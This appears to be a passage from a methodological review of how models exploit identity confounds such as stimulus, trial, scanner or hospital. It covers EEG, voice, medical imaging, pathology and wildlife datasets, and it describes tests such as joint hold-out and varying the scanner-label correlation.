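The mPower voice recordings allow a comparison between the effects of recognising people and of age. Brenner, van Alen and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Parkinson's Disease from Voice*, classified the recordings with a support vector machine. With one set of features, accuracy was 83% with a record-wise split and 71% when they kept each person's recordings together. It fell to 61% when they removed half the data to balance age, sex and diagnosis, compared with 70% when they removed half at random. So recognition accounted for about 12 points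 and the imbalances for about nine. Some of the nine may be due to balancing the diagnoses, since a model can no longer gain accuracy by favouring the more common one.

Few researchers report such a baseline, although it takes almost no computing time. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 13 studies of Parkinson's disease and the voice. Seven gave the ages of both patients and controls, and none tested how well age alone predicted the diagnosis. In the team's own dataset, summer school participants with no experience of voice research had found the problem with age within hours.

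A metadata-only baseline near chance is more reassuring. In *Parcel2Progression* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, a model that received only the metadata had an AUROC of 0.58, so those variables alone could not have produced a high score. However, this check covers only recorded metadata. The public release of Bridge2AI Voice does not name the clinical sites, so outside researchers cannot test whether the American recordings also differ by clinic.

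## Checking signal recordings for signatures of the stimulus, trial, session and site

A subject-wise split ensures only that the people in the test set are new. The videos they watched, the viewing order and the recording site may all be the same as in training, and any of these can predict the label.

### Film clips with a fixed emotion

FACED is the largest public EEG dataset on emotion. Its 123 participants all watched the same 28 video clips, three for each of eight emotions and four neutral ones. The dataset's designers assigned each clip its emotion label, regardless of what the viewer felt.

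*Stimulus identity rather than emotion drives EEG classification on the FACED dataset* (2026) reports three results that are hard to explain if the classifiers detect emotion. A linear classifier and a network called CLISA were about as accurate when viewers said they had not felt the assigned emotion as when they said they had. Accuracy fell when the viewers' own reports replaced the assigned labels. It rose when the researchers kept only one clip per emotion, although this removed two-thirds of the data.

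A model that recognises clips would produce all three results. It must link three clip signatures to each label when there are three clips per emotion, but only one when there is a single clip. Each result also has another possible explanation. People may misreport their feelings, which would lower any model's accuracy on self-reports, and using a single clip per emotion makes each class more uniform.

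Xu and Plataniotis examined CLISA and two later networks, MSHCL and DAEST. Their probe identified clips far more often than chance, but a probe could do that using only the emotion. In a two-class version of FACED, the positive and negative classes have 12 clips each, so picking at random from the correct class would be right 8.3% of the time. The probe was right 27% to 59% of the time, so the embeddings must contain more than the class. With all nine labels, the same calculation gives 33%. The probe reached only 25% for MSHCL, which emotion alone could explain.

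Even when the clip can be identified, it may not affect the score, so Xu and Plataniotis also held out people and clips together. They trained each network's final classifier without a group of people and a group of clips, then compared its accuracy on the held-out people for clips in the training set and for new clips. As a control, they repeated this with the training labels shuffled between blocks, where a block is one person's recording of one clip. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for the two-class version, where guessing gives 50.

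| Network | Known clips | New clips | Known clips, shuffled labels | New clips, shuffled labels | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.72 | 60.21 | 55.33 | 61.71 | 17.90 |
| MSHCL | 76.42 | 74.02 | 55.43 | 58.37 | 5.35 |
| DAEST | 81.76 | 61.01 | 54.73 | 60.10 | 26.12 |

The scores with shuffled labels are above 50 because the released code for each network keeps the training epoch that scores highest on the test data. Picking the highest of many scores favours lucky ones, and luck raises the score more on new clips because that test set is smaller, which hides part of the drop. DAEST lost 20.75 points on new clips with the real labels but gained 5.37 with shuffled labels, so the corrected drop is 20.75 + 5.37 = 26.12 points. This correction assumes that luck adds as much to a score with real labels as to one with shuffled labels, which may not be quite true.

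On new clips, CLISA and DAEST did about as well with shuffled labels as with real ones, so there is no sign that they detected emotion. MSHCL still scored 74% with real labels, compared with 58% with shuffled ones. Its embeddings also revealed the least about which clip was playing.

Across all the datasets, the corrected drops ranged from 2 to 44 points. The 44-point drop came from the nine-label version of FACED, where each test covered only the three emotions that had lost training clips, so a shortage of examples may explain some of it. But the figures are also too low in one respect, because the researchers retrained only the final classifier, and the rest of each network had already trained on every clip.

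Splitting by person alone is still an accepted way to score the FACED dataset. *Emotion classification*, a task page for Meta's NeuralBench benchmark, specifies that split.

### Repeated pictures and meaningless categories

The same problem arises when researchers show a few pictures many times to get more data. In a dataset from Stanford University, ten people saw 72 pictures in six categories, such as human faces and fruit, and saw each picture 72 times. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) found 19 papers that used this dataset to recognise a picture's category from EEG. At least 18 of them tested their models on pictures that were also in the training set.

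Kilgallen and colleagues rebuilt eight models from seven of these papers and tested each on both known and new pictures. Accuracy was 40% to 51% on known pictures and 35% to 43% on new ones, while guessing would give 17%. Recognising pictures therefore added 4 to 8 points, but most of what the models had learned carried over to new pictures. The newer networks also beat the original model by 4 to 8 points on new pictures, so Kilgallen and colleagues go too far when they say that all the progress since the original study appears to vanish on new pictures.

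To show that the models had learned to recognise individual pictures, the researchers sorted the 72 pictures into 12 meaningless groups, each with one picture from every category. Guessing would give 8.3% accuracy. The eight models scored 8% to 9% on new pictures but 11% to 19.5% on pictures they had seen in training. Testing only on the training pictures could have led to the false conclusion that the brain distinguishes these groups.

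Using more pictures does not easily fix this. *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding* (2024) reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which each of five meaningless groups had 23 objects. All six models still beat the 20% expected from guessing, and most reached about 30%.

Those models were trained and tested on the same person. Xu and Plataniotis instead assigned emotion clips to meaningless groups and tested models on new people. On SEED, a smaller dataset with 15 clips, CLISA's accuracy at identifying the group was 39 percentage points higher for clips seen in training than for new clips, and DAEST's was 47 points higher. A clip's signature therefore carries over from one viewer to another, so holding people out of training does not remove it.

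### The dispute over block designs

The dispute over whether slow drifts in the signal reveal the class began with a 2017 experiment. Six people viewed 2,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object, with all 50 photographs of each kind shown in one 25-second block. The reported accuracy in identifying the kind of object from the recordings was 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Both the training and test sets contained recordings from every block.

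Li, Johansen and colleagues (2021), in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, argued that the network had recognised the blocks. They reanalysed the original data and also recorded six people of their own. Their main evidence was:

- When they trained on five of the original participants and tested on the sixth, accuracy fell to about 3%.
- When they trained on one run through the blocks and tested on another run by the same person, accuracy fell to chance once they had filtered out slow drifts. Differences between people cannot explain this.
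- When they showed the pictures in random order, every classifier was at chance. They then gave all the pictures in a block the same arbitrary label, and accuracy on unfiltered data was nearly perfect.

Their 2018 preprint, *Training on the test set?*, reports 92.9% accuracy on the original data from a single one-millisecond reading of the electrodes, taken at a random moment while a picture was on the screen. The brain's response to a picture changes from moment to moment, so a signal that works equally well at any instant is more likely to come from the block than from the response to the picture.

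The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*. They conceded that they had used unfiltered data by mistake and that drift had inflated the 83%. After filtering, their best network reached 48.8% using only activity between 55 and 95 cycles per second, which slow drift should not affect. They blamed the critics' results on sessions of more than 23 minutes without breaks, in which, they said, attention lapses and drift dominates. They also recorded their own random-order session, half as long, and pooled the participants' data. Their networks then predicted arbitrary block labels at most 9 percentage points above chance.

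The 48.8% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because every block still appeared in both the training and test sets. The team's blank-screen test between blocks would miss a signature that stops when the pictures stop. Muscle tension could produce such a signature, since it creates fast signals at the scalp and may differ from block to block.

With the true labels, the original team's networks also scored at chance on the random-order recording. The team attributes this to rapid random presentation suppressing the brain's response to each picture. Random order alone cannot explain the failure, because the Stanford pictures were also shown in random order, and models still recognised the categories of new pictures. The Stanford task was easier, though, with six broad categories and longer pauses.

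The critics are right about the 83%. It is still unclear how much of the 48.8% reflects the objects. A test on new blocks from the same people, recorded with the original team's short sessions and breaks, could settle this.

### Trials in which the speaker never changes

A hearing aid could amplify the voice its wearer is listening to if it could identify that voice from EEG. To collect data for this, researchers play two voices at once and ask the listener to attend to one of them for a whole trial. A network can therefore pick the correct voice by recognising the trial from drifts in the EEG.

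*Breaking Shortcut Learning for Cross-Trial EEG-Guided Target Speech Extraction via Two-Stage Training* (Shin, Choi and Lee, 2026) tested NeuroHeed, a network that takes EEG and mixed sound and returns one voice. The main dataset has 16 listeners, each with eight trials of about six minutes. When segments from every trial were in both the training and test sets, NeuroHeed returned the attended voice for 87% of segments. A probe identified which of the eight trials a segment came from, using NeuroHeed's EEG embeddings, with 55% to 76% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

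The researchers then replaced each test segment of EEG with one from at least 30 seconds away in the same trial, so that it no longer matched the sound. Accuracy stayed at 87%. When they retrained the network with the EEG of one trial paired with the sound of another, accuracy was again 87%. This EEG contained no valid information about the sound, so the network could only have used it to identify the trial.

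On new trials, NeuroHeed averaged 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The standard deviation across runs was 36 points, so this average shows little except that the network was unreliable.

Shin and colleagues propose training in two stages. In the first, one network turns EEG into embeddings, another does the same for speech, and both learn to match each EEG segment to the speech the listener was attending to at that moment. The wrong answers are other passages by the same speaker from the same trial, so recognising the trial does not help the networks reject them.

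In the second stage, the EEG network stays fixed, and a separate network learns to extract the voice that the EEG embedding points to. For each training segment, let Δ be the embedding's similarity to the attended voice minus its similarity to the ignored one. The segment counts in training with weight

|tanh(5Δ)|

so a segment with Δ = 0.1 has a weight of 0.46, and one with Δ = 0 has none. If Δ is negative, the network must extract the ignored voice instead. This sounds perverse, but it teaches the network to follow the EEG even when the listener's attention may have wandered.

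This method chose the attended voice for 62.3% of five-second segments from new trials. On a second dataset, with 18 listeners and 50-second trials, it reached 70.4%, compared with 56% for NeuroHeed. Swapping EEG segments within a trial now cut accuracy to 45% and 50%, as expected if the network relies on the match between EEG and sound.

When the wrong answers were drawn from the ignored voice, the first stage alone picked the attended voice 40% of the time on the main dataset. This rose to 66% when the wrong answers were passages by the attended speaker. Drawing them at random from all speakers gave 64%, but results varied much more between runs. The listeners in these tests were also in the training data, so the scores apply to a known wearer in a new conversation.

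### Patients and controls recorded at different times

Site and time both predict the diagnosis in an EEG dataset on depression that Wong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CRCC*, assembled from 416 patients and 411 controls at seven sites. Two sites supplied only controls, one supplied only patients, and two others supplied 286 patients and five controls between them. A rule that gives everyone the majority diagnosis at their site would be right for 754 of the 827 people, or 91%. Using the same equipment at most of the sites did not weaken the link between site and diagnosis.

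Only two sites had a real mixture of patients and controls. At one, staff recorded 92 patients in one period and 40 controls in another, which the researchers describe as traditional practice. At the other, staff alternated between recording patients and controls under the same conditions, with 28 patients and 32 controls in total.

Wong and colleagues deliberately kept the site that recorded patients and controls in separate periods, to show the damage this causes. A model could use anything that changed between the periods, such as the room or the fit of the electrodes, to distinguish patients from controls at that site. No train-test split can prevent this, because any test set with both patients and controls from that site also contains recordings from both periods.

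A simple network had a balanced accuracy of 0.73 to 0.82 on new people from the sites it had trained on. On a new site, it scored 0.54 to 0.57 where the periods were separate and 0.49 to 0.53 where staff had alternated. The researchers attribute the higher scores on the new site to the separate periods. This is plausible, but a gap this small could be chance.

The paper's own method, which trains the network to hide the site, scored 0.56 at the alternating site with participants' eyes open and 0.67 with their eyes closed. With 28 patients and 32 controls, guessing would score between 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of tests, and only the eyes-closed result is outside that range.

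### Choosing what to hold out

The test set should be new in every identity that predicts the label, and in all of them at once. In practice:

1. Use the cross-tabulations of identity and label to list the identities that predict it, such as clip, trial, block, recording period or site.
2. Keep all records with the same identity together. The SEED participants watched the same 15 clips in three sessions, for example, so all three showings of a clip belong on the same side of the split.
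3. Hold out people and the other listed identities jointly, with grouped cross-validation along each.
4. Choose settings and the stopping point on validation records that are new in the same respects. The shuffled scores for FACED show what happens otherwise.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, to see what it returns when there is nothing to find.

Joint hold-out uses up data quickly. Suppose 120 people each watch 24 clips, giving 2,880 recordings, and we hold out 12 people and 6 clips.

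| | 18 training clips | 6 held-out clips |
|---|---|---|
| 108 training people | 1,944 recordings (training) | 648 |
| 12 held-out people | 216 | 72 (joint test) |

Only 2.5% of the recordings are in the joint test, so testing every recording once would take 10 × 4 = 40 models. Of the other 864 recordings, 216 come from new people watching known clips. These give the usual subject-wise score, and subtracting the score on the 72 joint-test recordings estimates how much knowing the clips adds. The confidence interval should come from resampling clips as well as people, because 24 clips are a small sample of all the clips that could evoke an emotion.

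When there are few stimuli, Kilgallen and colleagues recommend leaving out one per class at a time, which keeps as many as possible for training. This leaves at least 11 pictures per category in the Stanford data, but only two clips for most emotions in FACED. A poor score on FACED may then mean that two clips are too few to learn from, which is the same objection Little raises about people.

If a class has only one stimulus, or all the patients come from one period and all the controls from another, no train-test split can separate the label from the stimulus or period. The model then needs testing on another dataset, or on a part of the data where identity does not predict the label, such as the alternating site in the depression study. That part may be so small that only a large effect would be detectable.

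For emotion, Xu and Plataniotis suggest also using datasets such as DEAP, in which viewers rate their own feelings rather than having the label fixed by the clip. The clip can still predict the label if viewers tend to agree, so new clips are still needed. Careful splitting also matters, because Xu and Plataniotis cite a study in which accuracy on DEAP ranged from roughly 50% to 90% depending only on how the researchers divided the data.

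Swapping segments within a trial, as Shin and colleagues did, needs no extra data, but it works only for tasks that depend on matching two signals in time. If none of these options is available, researchers should report the score as accuracy on known clips, blocks or sites, and should not claim that the model detects the emotion or the disease.

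## Testing image models when identity no longer predicts the label

If one scanner recorded most of the patients in a dataset and another recorded most of the controls, a subject-wise split cannot show whether a model is recognising the scanner. Researchers can check this by testing the trained model on a set of images where the scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis or predicts the wrong one.

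### Keeping, removing and reversing the link

This test needs people from all four combinations of scanner and diagnosis, none of whom were in the training data. With 64 people, three test sets could look like this, where φ is the correlation between scanner and diagnosis:

| Link | φ | Patients, scanner 1 | Patients, scanner 2 | Controls, scanner 1 | Controls, scanner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
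| Kept | 0.5 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Removed | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Reversed | −0.5 | 8 | 24 | 24 | 8 |

In a hypothetical example, a classifier has a sensitivity (the share of patients it labels ill) of 0.9 on scanner 1 and 0.5 on scanner 2. Its specificity (the share of controls it labels healthy) is 0.5 on scanner 1 and 0.9 on scanner 2. Its balanced accuracy is 0.8 when the link between scanner and diagnosis is kept, 0.7 when it is removed and 0.6 when it is reversed.

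In fact, one balanced test set is enough. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, measure sensitivity and specificity on each scanner and calculate what the model would score at any φ:

sensitivity(φ) = (1 + φ)/2 · sens<sub>1</sub> + (1 − φ)/2 · sens<sub>2</sub>

specificity(φ) = (1 − φ)/2 · spec<sub>1</sub> + (1 + φ)/2 · spec<sub>2</sub>

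The fractions are the shares of patients and controls on each scanner. The formulas assume that half the people are patients and half are on each scanner. Averaging the two lines gives the balanced accuracy, which changes with φ along a straight line of slope

(Δsens − Δspec)/4

where Δ means the value on scanner 1 minus the value on scanner 2. In the example, the slope is (0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.2. A model that recognises only the scanner, and calls everyone on scanner 1 ill, has the steepest possible slope, 0.5.

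It helps to look at sensitivity and specificity for each scanner as well as the slope. If scanner 1 gives clearer images, both will be higher there, and the slope can be zero. A shortcut raises one and lowers the other. However, a difference in brightness that makes the model call more people ill on one scanner can have the same effect, even if scanner and diagnosis were unrelated in training. The best comparison is therefore with a second model, trained in the same way on data with no link between scanner and diagnosis.

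### What a single external test leaves open

The more familiar check is to test the model at a hospital that supplied no training data. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 516 studies of AI for medical images, only 6% of which had done this. Such a test is closer to real use than any rearrangement of data from the training hospitals, but a fall in the score can have many causes.

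A network with no shortcut might still score differently on X-rays from two sites, because the patients and the labelling methods can differ. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the external X-rays were all of outpatients in Indiana, and curators had labelled them by hand. Most of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital came from portable machines and showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Software had labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays from the radiologists' reports, counting pneumonia as present even if the radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility.

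The score can also fall when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution, collected over different but overlapping periods. The network's AUROC was 0.76 on the set it was developed from and 0.67 on the other.

A shortcut may also go undetected in an external test. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that detects tubes instead of the collapse could do well at any hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated.

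Changing φ leaves the people, scanners and labelling the same, so a change in the score comes from the link between scanner and diagnosis. However, the test covers only the identities that someone has recorded and thought to test. It also does not predict the score at a new hospital, so a model meant for wide use needs to be tested there too.

### Four photoacoustic scanners of the same model

Bender and colleagues give the most complete example of the φ test, using photoacoustic images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and detects the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. Haemoglobin absorbs strongly, so the images show blood supply and oxygen levels. Photoacoustic imaging is new and its datasets are small, so it is tempting to pool images from several machines.

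The researchers examined four machines of the same commercial model and found that each left its own fingerprint. Three of them, tested in a water tank, differed in laser energy, sensor noise and the signal from the membrane that covers the probe. The fourth produced ring-shaped noise in images of people, and streaks from four broken sensors out of 256. Another machine had a timing fault in every eighth sensor, which also caused streaks.

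They then tried to remove the fingerprints from images of 295 people's calves, taken on two of the machines at one hospital. Their correction realigned the badly timed sensors, filtered out the ring-shaped noise, averaged eight successive frames, filled in for the broken sensors and moved the skin to the same depth in every image. They scored how strongly the images depended on the machine on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correction cut this score from 0.440 to 0.189. Dependence on the disease stayed about the same (0.045 before and 0.043 after), so the correction had probably not removed much of the target pattern.

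A network trained on the corrected images still identified the machine with an AUROC of 1.0. It could not have been recognising the patients, because none of the people in the test images were in its training data. Even a central patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, gave an AUROC of 0.98 with images at six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with images at one.

The dependence score and the network's result are compatible, because the score gives more weight to the parts of the image that vary most. If we describe the images by uncorrelated components with variances λ<sub>i</sub>, and the correlation of each with the machine is r<sub>i</sub>, the score is

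Σ λ<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>² / √(Σ λ<sub>i</sub>²)

Suppose there are two components. The first has a variance of 10 and is unrelated to the machine, and the second has a variance of 1 and identifies the machine perfectly. The score is 1/√101, or about 0.10, even though a network could use the second component to identify the machine every time. Bender and colleagues also calculated the score using only enough components to explain 80% of the variance, so it could miss information about the machine in the rest. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a correction has worked.

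The researchers then tested whether a network would use the fingerprints when trained to diagnose peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply to the legs. They drew nine kinds of training set, with φ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Each set contained 48 patients and 48 controls, with 48 people on each machine, so neither the amount of data nor the share of patients could explain a difference in results. At φ = −0.5, for example, 36 of the patients were on machine 2 and 36 of the controls were on machine 1. For each φ, the researchers trained five networks on different draws and averaged their predictions.

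All the networks were tested on the same 64 people, 16 from each combination of machine and diagnosis. Those trained at φ = −0.5 did well when the test set had a link at least as strong in the same direction. Their AUROC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed, while the AUROC of networks trained at φ = 0 held steady. The bias was already visible at a training φ of ±0.25 and grew as the link strengthened. At φ = 1 and φ = −1, the differences in sensitivity and specificity between the machines reached their maximum of 1, because those networks classified everyone on one machine as ill and everyone on the other as healthy.

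The researchers point out that such a weak link was enough because the machine was much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUROC was only about 0.77. If the machine were harder to recognise or the disease easier to diagnose, a φ of 0.25 might do less harm.

Maps of the image regions that influenced the diagnosis fit this account. At φ = 0, the networks relied mainly on the centre of the image, where one would expect the disease to appear. As the link grew stronger, they relied more on areas above the skin and on an arc of noise that the correction had not fully removed. A transformer, a different type of network, showed the same pattern of results.

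This test could miss a moderate bias in the networks trained at φ = 0. With 16 people in each group, a sensitivity of 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.22, and the difference between two such groups has a margin of about 0.32. The two machines in the disease experiments were also different versions of the same model, and only one version had European certification. Two machines of the same version might be harder to tell apart.

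### Pneumonia, hip fractures and COVID-19

Earlier work on X-rays had changed the link between identity and label in training or in testing, but not in both. Zech and colleagues pooled the X-rays in their original proportions and also built five collections of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In each collection, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital differed between collections. They trained a network on each collection and tested it on new patients from the same collection and on the Indiana X-rays. The table's second column gives the AUROC of a rule that uses only the hospital, calculated from the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals.

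| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same collection | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Networks trained with a stronger link between hospital and diagnosis scored higher on the hospitals used in training. In Indiana, all four networks trained with a link scored lower than the one trained without. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each score there has a margin of error of about 0.09, and the ranking in the last column is uncertain. The rise in the third column is much clearer, and the link is the only thing the researchers changed on purpose.

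A simpler check is to take the network trained on the original pooled data and test it on each hospital separately. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the pooled test but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Within one hospital, the hospital's signature cannot help separate patients from controls, so much of the 0.931 came from ranking images from one hospital above images from the other. The check needs no new images, only the hospital name for each image and enough patients and controls from each hospital.

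Images can also reveal which department within a hospital they came from. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. The danger was small in this case because pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so predicting it from the department alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.51.

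When there are many identities, there may be too few images to build a test set for each value of φ. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues used matching instead in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). They had 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. They matched the fracture cases in the test data with controls who were similar in progressively more respects, and tested the same model with each set of controls.

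| Controls similar in | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chosen at random) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus hospital variables such as the scanner and the urgency of the order | 0.52 |

In the last row, the 95% interval ran from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than chance. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, better than the model did from the X-ray. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that patient and hospital variables were the main source of the model's predictions.

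When the researchers repeated the matching with another team's network, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. The earlier result therefore does not mean that networks cannot detect hip fractures. The researchers' own model was a logistic regression on features from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and each X-ray was shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. It may have been unable to detect a thin fracture line and so relied mostly on signs of the scanner and the patient's build. Matching also makes the task legitimately harder, because the unbroken hips of frail people who have just fallen may look more like broken ones.

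A model of this kind can mislead doctors even if its score is correct. A doctor who knows that the patient has fallen may treat the model's output as separate evidence, when it partly reflects the fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the model's output with the patient variables as if the two were independent. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the X-ray and the variables together, so the drop in performance was small in this dataset.

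The problem was more extreme in many early COVID-19 datasets, where every positive X-ray came from one source and every negative one from another, so φ was 1. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most of the published studies it discusses took their negative X-rays from a collection of children aged one to five. A network could classify those X-rays correctly by telling children from adults.

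DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this kind of dataset with 408 positive images, many of them cropped from scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Because φ was 1, every test set drawn from the same data would have the same link between source and label, so they tested their networks on a second dataset, from the region around Valencia in Spain. The networks lost half of their predictive performance. The same happened when networks trained on the Spanish dataset were tested on the first one, although both sources of the Spanish dataset were in one region.

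Because this was an external test, the researchers had to rule out other causes of the drop in performance. Performance fell at least as much with simpler models. The drop also did not shrink when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which made the labels more like those of the first dataset.

They also edited the images directly. X-rays usually carry a marker for the left or right side, and its style differed between sources. In one pair of images, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Because any edit can change a network's output, they also made 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. At most four of these had a larger effect than swapping the markers.

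DeGrave and colleagues argue that even the half that remained may not reflect COVID-19 alone. Their networks used the position of the patient's shoulders, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in the new hospitals' images, so the external score could be higher if infection rates differed between the sexes.

Later work suggests that careful collection can avoid at least the cruder signatures. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reported that sharpness and contrast could each distinguish positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early open dataset, but neither could in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The tests covered only particular shortcuts, so the curated datasets may contain others.

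### Tumour slides and the hospitals that prepared them

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain with two dyes and scan. The shade depends on the dyes and the staining time, and scanners differ in how they render colour and compress images. Much of the research uses The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that many hospitals have contributed to.

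Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied six types of cancer in TCGA. Networks identified the contributing hospital with an average AUROC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network that received only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences in who the hospitals treated explain little of this. Standardising the colours lowered the AUROC only modestly, and it stayed above 0.85 with every method.

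To see whether this affected predictions, the researchers ran cross-validation in two ways: one allowed slides from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, and the other kept all slides from a hospital together. Dividing the hospitals randomly could put nearly all the positive cases in one group, so they used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to find a division with a similar share of positive cases in each group.

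The study tested 58 properties of the patients and tumours. Keeping each hospital's patients entirely in either the training set or the test set lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 properties that networks could predict when the two sets shared hospitals, 20 were no longer detectable when they did not. The AUROC fell most for properties that differed most between hospitals and had the least effect on how the tissue looks. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer, for instance, it fell from 0.798 to 0.507. It hardly changed for tumour grade and hormone-receptor status, which are known to affect the tissue's appearance.

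Keeping hospitals together has the same ambiguity as an external test, because new hospitals also bring domain shift. Slides from the University of Chicago provide a more specific test. It was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry, so the hospital predicts the wrong label for its few patients with European ancestry. Networks trained with slides from this hospital wrongly assigned African ancestry to these patients more often than networks trained without slides from it. An identity shortcut would produce this result, but the comparison included only three such patients.

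Many pathology models now start from a foundation model, pretrained on a vast number of slides. One might hope that such variety would teach the network to ignore staining. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 small images from TCGA, covering five cancers and five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated a *robustness index*:

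R = (neighbours with the same cancer) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, and a linear classifier using its embeddings identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer with 83%. The index needs to be read alongside such accuracies because embeddings with no information would have an index of about 1. This is because two images picked at random from this dataset are as likely to share a cancer as a centre (21% in both cases).

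The researchers also traced the errors of a simple classifier that gives each image the most common label among its neighbours. Each error came from neighbours whose label differed from the image's. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the image. For the foundation model Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. The model had placed different cancers from one centre closer together than the same cancer from different centres.

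A larger benchmark, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), came to a similar conclusion after testing 20 models on 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives their scores as 0.463 to 0.877, with no model fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, a linear classifier could still identify the medical centre of most images for all 20 models. The 2026 journal version of the benchmark paper reports that correcting the colours and the embeddings reduced the resulting diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them.

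Training a network on diagnoses may not make the hospital harder to identify from its features. In 2023, *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks of the same design on slides from more than 140 hospitals. Features from a network trained on everyday objects identified the hospital with 70% accuracy, while features from one trained to classify cancers in TCGA did so with 86% accuracy. Some of the increase could come from learning about tissue in general, but one would also expect an increase if hospital signatures had helped to predict the type of cancer.

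Pathology models may be becoming more robust. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes extra training that raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 on the benchmark by Kömen and colleagues. The training also improved results on other pathology tasks.

### Wildlife cameras and swapped faces

Ecologists count animals with camera traps, which stay in one place and take a picture when something moves. The background hardly changes between pictures, and each species tends to visit some places more than others, so a network can use the place to predict the species. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from twenty camera traps to compare how well networks performed at places in the training data and at new ones. The networks did very well at familiar places and much worse at new ones, especially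 when they had to name the species instead of just finding the animal.

That comparison is an external test, so part of the fall may come from unfamiliar vegetation and lighting. The φ test would need pictures of the same species at several cameras. For instance, if nine in ten animals at one camera are raccoons, the informative pictures are those of the other animals there. A network that relies on the location will label too many of them as raccoons, but will not make that mistake with the same species at other cameras.

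In deepfake detection, the identity is the person in the picture. A detector should find traces of manipulation, such as a seam where software has pasted one person's face onto another's head. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Identity Leakage*, showed that a simple classifier could identify people from the features of detectors trained only to tell real images from fake ones. They argue that this is a major reason detectors do badly on new datasets. A swapped face does not exactly match either of the two people it came from, so the real and fake images in a dataset show slightly different sets of faces. A detector can therefore learn which faces are fake without learning what a manipulation looks like.

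The φ test can miss this case. A dataset may have equal numbers of real and fake videos under each person's name, so that φ is zero, while the faces in the images still predict the label. Researchers would then need to group images by facial similarity, for example with a face-recognition network, and balance the labels within those groups instead of under each name in the metadata.

### Hiding the target

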